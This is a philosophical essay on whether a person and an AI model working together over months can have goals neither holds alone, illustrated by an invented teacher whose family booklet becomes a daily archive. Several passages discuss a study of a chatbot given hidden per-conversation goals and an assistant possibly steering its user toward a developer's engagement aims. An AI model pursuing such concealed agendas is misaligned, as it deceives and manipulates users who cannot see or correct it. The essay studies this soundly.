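# Whether Human-AI Systems Can Have Goals of Their Own, Distinct from Their Users' Goals

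## What the question asks

A human-AI system is a person and an AI program considered together while they work on something. Philosophers have long argued about whether firms, committees and other group agents can want something that none of their members wants. Whether a human-AI system can have goals of its own is a new version of that question, about a group of just one person and one language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude). They talk for weeks or months, and software carries notes from each conversation into the next. The person may end up doing things she never set out to do, and it is then unclear whose goal she is pursuing.

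In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher asks an AI assistant in January to help her finish a family history to print and give to her relatives. The assistant has long-term memory and can read and write files in a folder they share. By July, she and the assistant are running a public archive of old letters and photographs, with a new post every day. She did not want a public archive in January, and a fresh session of the same model, given only her January request, would not propose one.

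### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the archive is the teacher's own goal and the assistant helped her reach it. Perhaps she always wanted her family to be remembered, and a booklet was just the first form she thought of. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes human goals as hierarchical, partly latent and changing over time. Some people also turn to an assistant before they have worked out what they want. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) proposes that an assistant should first ask such a writer how her ideas fit together, and start drafting only once she has an outline.

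Another possibility is that the archive is now the teacher's own goal, and that she acquired it through the assistant's influence. In ordinary influence, one party changes another's beliefs, preferences or acts while the two remain separate agents. Friends and advertisers do this all the time. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that putting a wish into words can make it more exact. In his example, a diner orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once the diner names a number, he has an interest in getting exactly that number. The assistant may do the same to the teacher if it asks whether she would like to post weekly or daily. She had no view about frequency until then, but her answer gives her a schedule to keep. Whether a goal acquired this way is fully hers depends on one's theory of autonomy.

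It is also possible that the archive serves the assistant, or the company behind it, and that the teacher is the means. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot called "Day" and gave it a hidden goal for each conversation. Twenty-two adults talked with Day for a month, about 75 hours in all, and did not know about the goals at first. The source of any hidden goal in the teacher's assistant would be less visible than it was in the study. It might be a company's wish that its customers come back every day, which a daily post would encourage.

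The last explanation is that the archive is a goal of the pair. A pair is one human user and one AI system in repeated interaction, including any memory or files they share. A joint goal is a goal of the pair that is not also a goal of the user, the AI or the developer taken alone. Under this strict definition, if the teacher would keep wanting the archive and working toward it during a month on her own, it is her goal and not a joint one, however it began. The invented case does not specify whether she would.

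Yun and colleagues describe a related idea, "hybrid agency", in which a person and a chatbot shape goals together and create outcomes that neither would have produced independently. Creating such an outcome isn't enough to establish a joint goal, because two people can do so without anyone aiming for it, as when two cyclists collide and dent their bikes.

### Goals, effects and stable states

A system has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about a particular outcome and, more importantly, if it changes its means of reaching that outcome when circumstances change.

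*Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, describes an experiment in which researchers from several Japanese universities put 22 cars on a 230-metre single-lane circuit and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres per hour. The cars flowed smoothly at first, but then a shock wave began to travel backwards through the line, so that some cars almost stopped and others sped up to 40 to catch the car in front. The jam was an effect of the drivers' combined behaviour. None of them wanted it, and it was not a goal of the line of cars either, because if most of the cars were removed, the jam would dissolve and nothing in the remaining traffic would work to bring it back.

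The archive could have come about in the same way. Suppose the assistant ends each reply with a small suggestion and the teacher accepts most of them. After 180 evenings there is a public archive with a daily post, though neither the teacher nor the assistant, nor the pair as a whole, ever aimed to create one.

A ball in a bowl looks more like a goal-seeker than a traffic jam does, because it rolls back when pushed and ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, call these two properties persistence and plasticity and treat them as the signature of goal-directed systems. Their example is a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the target ship once the whales have gone, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. The philosopher Ernest Nagel,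 whose account they retell, excluded the ball even though it seems to have both properties. His reason was that a ball has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another, whereas a torpedo has one that works the rudder.

An obstacle shows the difference. If you glue a ridge halfway down the bowl, the ball stops there because it can only roll downhill. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state to which a changing system returns after small disturbances. Many human habits are attractors too, as when a couple drift back into the same quarrel every Christmas without planning to.

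In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary attractor but add three conditions: an action must begin in relation to the goal, the system must compensate for disturbances or change strategy along the way, and the action must end meaningfully, through success, persistence or coherent abandonment. The last condition is hard to apply to the daily archive, which has no last post, whereas a family history is finished when the booklet reaches the relatives. One would have to judge whether the archive meets that condition from how the teacher and the assistant carry on, or from how they stop.

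Lee and McShea report that philosophers have not agreed on necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness, and they argue that it comes in degrees. A given human-AI pair may therefore have goals of its own only to some degree, and formal measures of goals are attempts to quantify that degree.

A rough test is still possible. Suppose the website hosting the archive shuts down. If the posts stop and neither party brings them up again, the archive was probably an effect or a habit. If the archive is on another site within a week, and the two start asking readers for letters when the teacher's own run out, then something has the archive as a goal. The test doesn't show whether that goal belongs to the teacher or to the human-AI system, because a teacher who simply wanted the archive would do all of this too.

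### Agents and users

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Computer scientists often define the term more broadly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. One of them, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

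*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition: an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adjust to a wider pipe. A firm that sets prices is an agent because it would adjust them if its customers began to care more about price. This definition also distinguishes incidental influence from directed influence, because only a system that would adapt in this way is trying to affect the result.

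Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which bears directly on pairs. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat goes on switching as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also observe that a goal-directed whole can emerge from components that are not agents themselves, as happens in some machine-learning systems. A defender of joint goals needs something like this to be possible. The teacher and her assistant are a very different case, though, because the teacher is already an agent by any definition. It is therefore tempting, and often correct, to explain the pair's behaviour by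 what she wants.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever, human or AI, issues the initial request for an agent's services. An agent does not become a user by replying with questions or proposals. In a human-AI pair, the user is the human, so the teacher remains the user from January to July, even if most of the ideas come from the assistant by then. This definition does not determine whose goal the work now serves.

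### What accumulates and what was there before

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Software builds a reply by repeatedly picking one, adding it to the text and running the model again. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and keep within certain limits. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so anything specific to the teacher has to be stored in the current conversation, in the notes that the memory software saves and feeds back in, or in the shared folder. Tools are other programs that the model can call, for instance to search the web or publish a page.

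*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a work on AI agents for cosmology, puts this in symbols. An agent is $\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{C}, \tau)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model, $\mathcal{C}$ the context (the information that the model receives) and $\tau$ its tools. The system draws its action at step $t$ from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1})$$

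Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the high-level goal, $\mathcal{T}$ the available tools and $\mathcal{C}_{t-1}$ the context just before the step. For the teacher's assistant, $\mathcal{L}$ is the same as for every other customer who uses that model, while $\mathcal{C}$ is specific to her and can grow every evening. $\mathcal{G}$ has no time index, so it stays constant. In January it was "finish the family history". If something else later took its place, the formula allows it to have entered only through the context, as a note or file that the assistant used in later sessions without checking.

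A good deal can change that way. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) presents an agent that works out the hidden rules of a business database. It edits a field, checks what else changes (a new quantity also alters the total, for example), and writes down a rule, which it can later refine or retire. The agent adapts only through these stored rules, and its language model stays the same. Notes about the teacher could work similarly. If the assistant records in March that a stranger's comment on a photograph delighted her, the note can shape what it proposes in April.

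Even in a fresh session, a model has dispositions from training that no user chose. Yun and colleagues describe how safety training and written rules limit what a chatbot will do, and *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that a single agent can have several competing sources of goals. The fresh session in the archive case therefore proves only that the archive project was not already in the model. The model could still have a general habit of suggesting a next step, or a larger audience, to every user. Over six months, that habit would inflate many modest projects, and the explanation would then be the training rather than anything specific to this pair.

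### The intentional stance

Saying that a human-AI pair "wants" something means taking the intentional stance, which is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer. In principle, one could predict its next move from its physics (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but with a good chess program neither method is workable in practice, even for its designers. One can instead predict the move by assuming that the computer aims to win and has information about the position, then working out the most rational move. Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. Ten years later, he argued that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense, and that the stance's success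 or failure is an objective fact. He excluded a lectern because everybody already knows it will stay where it is, so saying that it wants to stay there adds no predictive power.

The lectern example is a reason for caution about attributing goals to pairs. If the teacher's wishes and the model's known habits already predict everything that happens, saying "the pair wants an archive" adds nothing. But Dennett's criterion gives some reason to take the statement literally if treating the two as one agent predicts things that we could not predict by treating them separately.

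There is disagreement about how literally to take such language when it describes the model alone. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) regards it as harmless shorthand as long as everyone understands it that way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that the answer depends partly on whether language models have robust dispositions to act. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) is more willing to take the language literally. It relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a practical problem for this approach. We can work out what a dog believes from its behaviour because we have a fair idea of its drives, but with a language model we are unsure of both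 the drives and the beliefs, and many different attributions fit the same behaviour. A human-AI pair has the same problem because it includes a language model. Even if a description of the pair as one agent is good, another that attributes the goal to the teacher instead may be equally good, and Dennett accepts that two such descriptions can both be accurate.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose someone becomes worried about the archive because yesterday's post included a living cousin's divorce papers. Two obvious checks are to test the model in fresh sessions and to ask the teacher what she wants.

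If the archive is the teacher's own goal, or one she took on under the assistant's influence, asking her should reveal it, although she may not be able to say how she came by it. If it is a goal of the AI or the developer, examining the model and its instructions closely may reveal it, much as Day's hidden goals came out when the researchers showed participants its instructions. With a joint goal, both checks could find nothing. The model might not propose an archive, and the teacher might honestly say that she would be happy with the booklet and that the archive is just what the two of them do in the evenings, yet they would still add another post the next day. To find the goal, someone would have to examine the teacher and the assistant together, with the memory and the files in place.

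The remedy changes as well. Retraining the model might address a developer's goal but do little about one stored partly in six months of notes. Molinaro and colleagues observe that AI systems typically lack information about why a person is pursuing a task. They propose an explicit, continuously updated record of the person's goals, partly stated by the person and partly inferred by software. For the teacher, much would depend on how that record treated her original reason. If the software inferred her goal from what she did in July, it would record the archive as her goal, and the assistant would keep helping her with it.

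## When a person and an AI count as one system

There are three established ways to treat the teacher and her assistant as one system, and the choice between them affects whose goal the archive is. Philosophers of the extended mind would count the assistant as part of the teacher's mind. Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms treat people and machines as a single unit because it helps them analyse the work. The cybernetician Valentin Turchin described how separate parts can come under a new level of control and become a new individual. Only Turchin's idea would give the pair a goal that neither has alone.

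### Otto's notebook

In 1998, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers asked in *The Extended Mind* where the mind stops and the world begins. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps information in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address before setting off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

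A notebook counts as part of its owner's mind only if it is reliably available and easy to access, and if its owner automatically endorses what is in it, as Otto does when he walks to 53rd Street without checking a map. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a language model used well fails the last condition because a sensible user checks its answers, so the model is "consulted, not extended". But this depends on how people use it. If the teacher accepts whatever the assistant tells her, she meets the condition, so the assistant oddly becomes more a part of her mind the less carefully she uses it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic endorsement and allows for the fact that an AI system, unlike a notebook, adapts to its user.

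Otto reads his own notebook, but the teacher may never look at the notes that the assistant's memory software saves. The assistant depends on those notes, so if anyone is in Otto's position, it is the assistant. The shared folder is a better candidate for an extension of the teacher's mind, since she opens it herself to find out which aunt wrote which letter.

In the museum story, Otto's notebook contains only a belief, and his desire to see the exhibition is in his head. If the notebook also contained the line "see every new exhibition", and Otto acted on it whenever he read it, then by the same reasoning that would be one of his desires, even when he could not recall it. A line in the shared folder about posting every day would likewise be the teacher's own goal. Asking her what she wants without the folder could miss that goal, just as questioning Otto without his notebook could miss his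 desire.

On the extended mind view, the assistant is part of the user's mind, so a goal that seems joint is just the user's. The view also challenges the test of leaving the teacher without the assistant for a month to find out what she wants. A defender would say that this removes part of her mind, so a goal that disappears could still have been hers. The definition of a joint goal avoids this objection by taking the user to be the person without the assistant, which is a choice of terms and not a discovery about minds. The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks the whole extended-mind debate is likewise only about what to call "mental".

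Later versions of the thesis drop the comparison with the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which is mainly about delusions that people develop with chatbots, describes a "second wave" of theorists who hold that a tool can complement the brain without working like it. One of the paper's examples is a company of actors who used props, diagrams of the plot and bodily positions to remember a very large number of roles. This view suits language models better, because a model is useful to the teacher largely for what she cannot do herself. But the actors were still the ones who wanted to put on the play, and spreading their remembering over the stage did not give the stage any aims.

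### Cockpits and control rooms

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, existing theories of safety could not explain how the operators had become so confused about what was happening inside the plant. Partly in response, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a new field in 1983, cognitive systems engineering. It analyses people and machines together as one basic unit doing cognitive work, called a joint cognitive system. Before landing, for example, airline pilots set small markers called speed bugs around the airspeed dial so that nobody has to remember the speeds. A researcher who tested only the pilots' memories would not understand how the crew gets the speeds right.

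A researcher who treats a cockpit crew as one system decides where that system ends. She can include the air traffic controllers or leave them out, depending on what she wants to explain. The system's goal, landing the plane, comes from the crew's job, and the pilots, the airline and the passengers all want that already.

An analyst who visited the teacher in January would record the task as producing a family history, and would later describe the archive as drift away from it. An analyst who first came in July would record the task as running the archive. The method gives no way to choose between these descriptions, because both analysts take the task as given. The idea of a joint cognitive system is useful for finding out how the teacher and the AI get a post online every evening, but it can't be used to determine whether they have a goal of their own.

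Much the same is true of AI systems without a person in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare language model may appear once developers add other software around it. In its example, models failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably well with explicit steps for reasoning and verification. The larger system gained an ability, but its goal was still the one set by the rules of Hanabi.

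### A new level of control

Turchin introduced the metasystem transition in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1970). In such a transition, separate parts come under a new, higher level of control and form a single system, called a metasystem. The standard example is the first multicellular organisms. Cells that used to live and divide independently came under the control of signals from the rest of the body, and the body could then do things that no single cell does, such as hunt. Turchin saw the whole history of animals as a series of such transitions. An animal that controls its position can move, one that controls its reflexes can learn associations, and one that controls its associations can think.

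A pair that had gone through such a transition could have a joint goal, because the new level of control might steer toward something that neither part was seeking. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit uses the term hierarchical agency for agents made up of other agents. But it is hard to find anything in a human-AI pair that could exercise this control. If the teacher does it, the goal is hers, and if the assistant does it, the goal is the assistant's or its developer's.

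The shared memory is the most promising candidate. Suppose the assistant writes itself a note to keep the archive going and to ask for more material whenever fewer than ten letters are left. Every evening the model reads the note and counts the letters in the folder. When there are nine, it suggests that the teacher ring a cousin, and she does. The count is a measurement, ten is the level it is compared with, and the call is the action that corrects the shortfall. The note does nothing until a model reads it, but that need not rule it out as a controller, since a gene also does nothing until a cell reads it.

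Whether this would be a joint goal depends on how the teacher and the assistant would each behave without the other. If the assistant, with the same notes, would press any other user for letters just as persistently, the goal is the assistant's. If the teacher would ring her cousins without a reminder, the goal is hers. If neither would seek letters alone, but together they find new ones whenever they run short, the control comes from their interaction, of which the note is only one part.

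A routine is a weaker candidate. The teacher's habit of opening her laptop every evening after the news brings her and the AI together at the right time, but it doesn't detect that the letters are running out or find a new website when the old one closes. Some routines can continue through disruption, as when a small shop opens at nine every weekday despite illnesses and changes of staff. It is often easier to describe opening at nine as the shop's goal than to add up what everyone who works there wants. However, the staff know the opening hours, and someone is usually responsible for them.

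Friendships can also sustain themselves. Two friends each do a little for the other's good and a little to keep the friendship going, and they tend to make up after a quarrel. If the teacher and the assistant had settled into something like this, they might be preserving their evenings together, with the archive as their current project. We would then expect them to start another project within days of finishing the archive. Preserving the evenings would still not be a joint goal if the teacher simply enjoyed the company, or if the developer had trained the model to keep people talking.

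It is also quite possible that nothing acts as the controller, and that the teacher and the assistant just react to each other. Turchin's idea describes what to look for in a pair but gives no reason to expect that we will find it.

### Coupling and constitution

The teacher's choices change the notes, the notes change the assistant's suggestions, and the suggestions change her choices. This mutual influence isn't enough to show that the teacher and the assistant form one system. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object to the same inference in the argument for the extended mind. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to the mathematician. But a pencil can affect someone's thinking without doing any thinking. Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a thing thinks depends on the kind of process inside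 it, and that extended-mind theorists wrongly look only at how the thing interacts with a person. This mistake is known as the coupling-constitution fallacy.

The same objection applies to goals. Players in a tennis rally are tightly coupled, because every shot depends on the one before, but their goals conflict, since each is trying to make the other miss.

Adams and Aizawa accept that it is logically possible for a mind to extend beyond the body, but they deny that this actually occurs (Piredda 2017, *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*). They also complain that supporters of extended cognition have no "mark of the cognitive", a criterion for which processes count as cognitive.

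Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* and again in his book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). In the book he agrees that coupling is not sufficient, and says that the coupled object must also play the right functional role in the person's thinking. He adds that it is a mistake to look at the pencil by itself, because a small region of the brain does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and we still count it as part of the system that does.

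This reply works well for a pencil, which cannot do a sum alone. It is less help with an assistant that can write and publish a post by itself, because one part of the system may well be producing the result alone, and then there is no need to bring in the whole. The reply does suggest that a defender of joint goals would have to show that the coupling has a function. In this case, the back-and-forth between the teacher and the assistant would have to be what keeps the archive going when something gets in the way.

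*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) requires more than coupling. It argues that an AI system goes from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it when three criteria hold: the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the function it takes over, and the two are causally coupled. It also argues that critics must either reject functionalism (the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays) or name something specific that is still missing. The paper states what would refute its account, such as long-term studies that fail to find the predicted convergence between person and system.

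One can accept all of this and still doubt that the person and the AI have joint goals. Suppose the assistant takes over remembering the family's birthdays and meets every criterion. It is then part of how the teacher remembers birthdays, but the wish to send the cards is still hers.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company needs a good reason to disrupt a system that someone relies on for their thinking, whether the system is part of their mind or only supports it. The paper traces the disagreement over which of these is true back to 2001.

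### Measuring the coupling

More recently, *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) treats alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) as a matter for the person and the AI together. It argues that an AI system that directs someone's attention and frames their choices is no longer a separate thing for that person to control. It calls the result "symbiotic cognition", a unit in which the person and the AI have complementary roles and constrain each other. As a sign that this is already happening, it cites people's acceptance of Spotify's yearly summary of their listening as knowledge about themselves. This is evidence that Spotify influences people, but not that they form one system with it, since people also accept horoscopes as knowledge about themselves.

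They suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over repeated interactions. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $H$ is the human's decision and $A$ is the AI's, it is

$$I(H;A) = \sum_{h,a} p(h,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h,a)}{p(h)\,p(a)}$$

where $p(h,a)$ is how often the human decides $h$ while the AI decides $a$. Take a simplified, invented case in which the teacher posts either a letter or a photograph each evening, each half the time, and the assistant suggests one or the other equally often. If her choice has nothing to do with the suggestion, the mutual information is 0. If they match on nine evenings out of ten it is about 0.53 bits, and if they always match it is 1 bit, the maximum here.

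The score would also be 1 bit if the assistant repeated what the teacher had already decided, or if the two had never been in contact and both chose letters on odd dates and photographs on even ones. It would be 1 bit even if she always did the opposite of what the assistant suggested. Gutoreva and colleagues offer a second measure, how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would show this last teacher in complete disagreement with her assistant. The two measures can therefore give opposite impressions of the same pair. Neither includes an outcome that the pair is trying to reach, so even a perfect measure of coupling would not settle whether the pair has goals.

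Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its concepts are still hard to turn into measurable variables. They also leave goal-setting and value judgments to the human. They say that misalignment becomes a property of the whole human-AI system, but it could be one in the way that a traffic jam is a property of a whole line of cars, without the system wanting something bad.

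One objection is that real coordination requires two parties who share intentions, represent a joint goal and adapt to each other at similar speeds. One reply is that people often coordinate well when they contribute unequally. That seems right. For example, a parent and a small child can tidy a room together, though the tidy room is usually the parent's goal.

### Who does the steering

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that developers pay too much attention to what single models can do. They say agency can emerge at the level of a whole system from interactions between simpler agents, people and the environment. They expand Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent so that, as well as adapting, a system must generate actions directed at some objective and represent how actions relate to outcomes. Each of these abilities comes in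 degrees. For example, a language model adapts to what is in its context, while a human can also imagine how things might have gone and change how they learn.

The teacher and her assistant pass this test together, but the teacher would pass it alone. Evidence that the pair is an agent in its own right would have to come from a situation in which neither could adapt without the other. Miehling and colleagues also state explicitly that their "functional agency" is autonomy over means, not ends. In their diagram of an agentic system, the human provides the initial task, so however inventive the system becomes, it is still working on that task.

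*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, a speculative forum post, describes a hypothetical future AI far more capable than any human and closely bound to one person. The two would form a single being if they met five conditions, including clear boundaries, a shared aim of self-maintenance and "normative closure", meaning a single standpoint on what to do. According to the post, a person and the company she works for don't meet the conditions because what is good for the company can be bad for her.

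Normative closure is close to what a joint goal requires, but the post treats it as something engineers would build, for instance by training the AI on the person's past choices and having the two deliberate together. It also says that goals can emerge from the AI and that the AI would have the final evaluation of what the combined being does, which would make the AI the controller. The post likens the person's lack of control to our heartbeats, which we don't consciously control but still regard as part of us. In this comparison, however, the person is in the position of the heart. Present-day assistants do not raise the problem in this form, since the post also requires the AI to think in ways its human partner could not understand, and a suggestion to post weekly is easy to understand.

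*Cyborgism* (2023) takes the opposite approach by trying to keep every goal on the human side. It proposes that AI safety researchers work with language models as "cyborgs", systems that combine human and artificial thought but in which only human preferences coordinate the thinking. The post compares an agent's preferences to a conductor, because they need not cause every thought as long as they influence the path at critical points. It recommends base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, because they have no consistent preferences that could compete with the human's.

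Its main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that shows many possible continuations of a text as a tree. The person reads the branches, removes the bad ones and continues from the good ones. If the model offers, for example, four continuations at each of eight points, the person is choosing among 65,536 possible texts, all of which come from the model. If every continuation involves a larger audience, the finished text will too, whichever ones the person chooses.

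*Cyborgism* itself warns of building a system in which the human is not the source of agency, and says this is hard to rule out while our intuitions about agency remain informal. It adds that people will always want to save time by automating the human's part. It also says that further training makes models more goal-directed, and it advises against using models like the teacher's assistant for that reason. The teacher still has one strong form of control, because she can delete the assistant's notes and start again, while the assistant has no such power over her. But if she never uses that power, it may do little to steer the project.

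### Goals in one place, plans in another

An agent needs goals, an ability to plan, an awareness of its situation and some means of acting, but different people or things can supply these. This is easy to overlook because people usually make and carry out the plans for their own goals. A map application can plan a route without having the goal of getting anyone there. Someone who hires a coach gets plans from the coach and acts on them herself. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, the plan and the skill, and tries to follow the patient's wishes.

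By July, the assistant might be doing most of the planning for the archive. The teacher knows which relatives are on speaking terms, and the two share the scanning, writing and publishing. Dividing the knowledge and work this way does not make the goal joint. If the goal belongs to one part of the system, the other parts serve it, and the system pursues it more capably than that part could alone.

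A company is a more suggestive case because, on a common view, it has the goal of increasing its value to shareholders, and its directors have a duty to pursue that goal whatever they want personally. A written goal in the shared folder could play a similar role, with the teacher and the assistant both working toward it as directors do. However, philosophers who regard companies as group agents usually point to procedures by which members make decisions. Directors also know what they have agreed to, while the teacher may never have read the file.

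Separating the parts of the system also shows how a planner with no goal for a project can still change it, by habitually suggesting a next step.

### Which AI is the partner

Whether the note about the letters belongs to the assistant or to the pair depends on what "the assistant" means. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six things a person might be talking to: the model's weights, a persona (the character the model presents), a single conversation or "instance", a whole system with memory and tools, a lineage of successive models, and all the running copies of one model, taken together.

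If the teacher's partner is an instance, she has had a new partner in every conversation, and no single pair has lasted six months. A goal that lasted from April to July must have been in the notes, the folder or the teacher. If the partner is the set of weights, she shares it with every other customer, and it contains nothing about her letters. If the partner is the persona, it might outlast the model, provided the next model presents the same character.

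Counting the whole system as the AI, including its memory and tools, comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "my assistant". It also makes it hardest to attribute a goal to the person and the AI jointly, because a goal that is written in the notes and pursued by the model then looks like the AI's own. Someone who counts the notes as shared by the person and the AI, as the definition of a pair does, can describe the same facts as a goal of the pair. The disagreement is partly verbal, and specifying which notes and files stay in place when testing what each party does alone would make it less so.

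Philosophers have not settled where one AI ends and another begins. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses two views. The "instance-persona" view treats a stretch of one conversation in which the persona stays stable as a candidate mind. The "model-persona" view groups together all the stretches in which the same model has that persona. In the account the paper examines, a change of model breaks the continuity even if the user's conversation carries on. The teacher might not notice such a change if the new model read the old notes and asked her for letters as usual. If the new model did so, that would be some evidence that something other than the original model sustained the archive.

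*The Artificial Self* found in experiments that telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. Because these identities were assigned by instruction, the finding does not show that months with one user would have the same effect. But it does complicate any comparison between the teacher's assistant and a fresh session. If the developer's instructions describe the first as a long-term companion and the second as a helper for a single conversation, that difference alone might lead them to treat the same January request differently.

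The paper also reports that how a model describes its own nature can change with the assumptions of the person it is talking to. After six months of hearing the teacher say "our archive", the assistant would probably say "ours" too, so asking it whose archive it is would be a poor way to settle the matter.

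## Shared intentions and group agents

When the teacher says "we run an archive", she may mean that she and the assistant do it together, as two neighbours might paint a fence. The neighbours share an intention that each of them has. She may also be making the stronger claim that she and the assistant make up a new agent, as the people in a firm do on some accounts. A firm can have a goal that its employees lack, so only this second reading could give the pair a goal that the teacher does not have.

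### What it takes to share an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Shared Agency* retells a case from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece staged in the park. The running looks identical, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle thought the difference is in what they intend. Each dancer intends something like "we are performing this", while each person caught in the rain just intends to get to the shelter.

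Searle also held that someone can have such a "we-intention" without a partner. A man pushing a stalled car may think "we are pushing it" when the stranger beside him is only stretching his calves. Similarly, the teacher might sincerely think of the archive as something that "we" do even if nothing in the assistant corresponds to that thought, and the intention would then be entirely hers.

Michael Bratman's account requires more of both parties. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out the conditions that Bratman offers as sufficient for a shared intention in a small group. Applied to two people and a house that needs painting, they are roughly these:

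- Each intends that the two of them paint the house. Each also intends that they do it because both intend it, with plans that fit together and with each responding to what the other does.
- Each believes that they will paint it if both keep their intentions, and that each will keep the intention only if the other does.
- Their intentions really do depend on each other in this way.
- All of this is common knowledge: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

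If the two then paint the house by responding to each other in ways that keep the work on course, they have acted on the shared intention. The requirement that plans fit together rules out a case where one person means to paint the whole house green and the other purple.

Ludwig doubts that anything after the first condition is necessary. When the stakes are high, people can sensibly form these intentions even if they think they will probably fail, and if they succeed, they have still done it together on purpose. He also shows that it is hard to say how well the plans must fit. In his example, two gangsters from rival families in Miami each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other's plan, and the plans fit together perfectly until they meet in a deserted lot. Both intend that they go to New York, but they don't share an intention to go. A teacher who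 wants to finish a booklet and a company that wants her back every evening could be in a milder version of this situation, because their plans would also fit together until the booklet was done.

### Which conditions a language model can meet

An assistant can easily fit its plans to the teacher's and respond to what she does. For example, if she decides to post the letters in date order, it reorders them. Common knowledge is harder to achieve but still possible. Within one conversation, the plan is in the text they share, but the next evening, common knowledge of it depends on what the memory software saved. The assistant may depend on the teacher without her depending on it, since it would stop when she did, while she might well carry on without it.

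The remaining question is whether the assistant has the intention. For Bratman, intending something partly consists in being disposed to plan how to do it and to reject plans that conflict with it. A line in the notes about posting daily could give the assistant both dispositions. Whether that amounts to an intention depends on how literally one takes talk of a model's beliefs and desires. If Ludwig is right that the first condition is sufficient, whether there is a shared intention depends entirely on this question.

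Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that an AI system cannot share an intention. On the account they adopt, at least one well-placed member of a group must know what the group is doing without observing it. They give the example of a playwright and an actor creating a play. The actor may not know why a scene comes where it does, but she can defer to the playwright, who does. If the playwright replaces the actor with an AI tool, they say, he no longer has anyone to defer to, because the tool isn't conscious and cannot give or receive reasons.

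They largely assume that AI systems lack consciousness, and their description of AI-assisted work as static doesn't fit an assistant whose suggestions change as its notes build up. But their point about deferring is useful. Suppose a niece asks why the archive has a new post every day. The teacher answers that the assistant suggested it, and the assistant's notes contain only the words "post daily". Nobody then knows the reason, which counts against saying that the two are posting daily together on purpose. But the pair could still have a goal, because a system can keep changing its means to reach an outcome even if no part of it can explain why.

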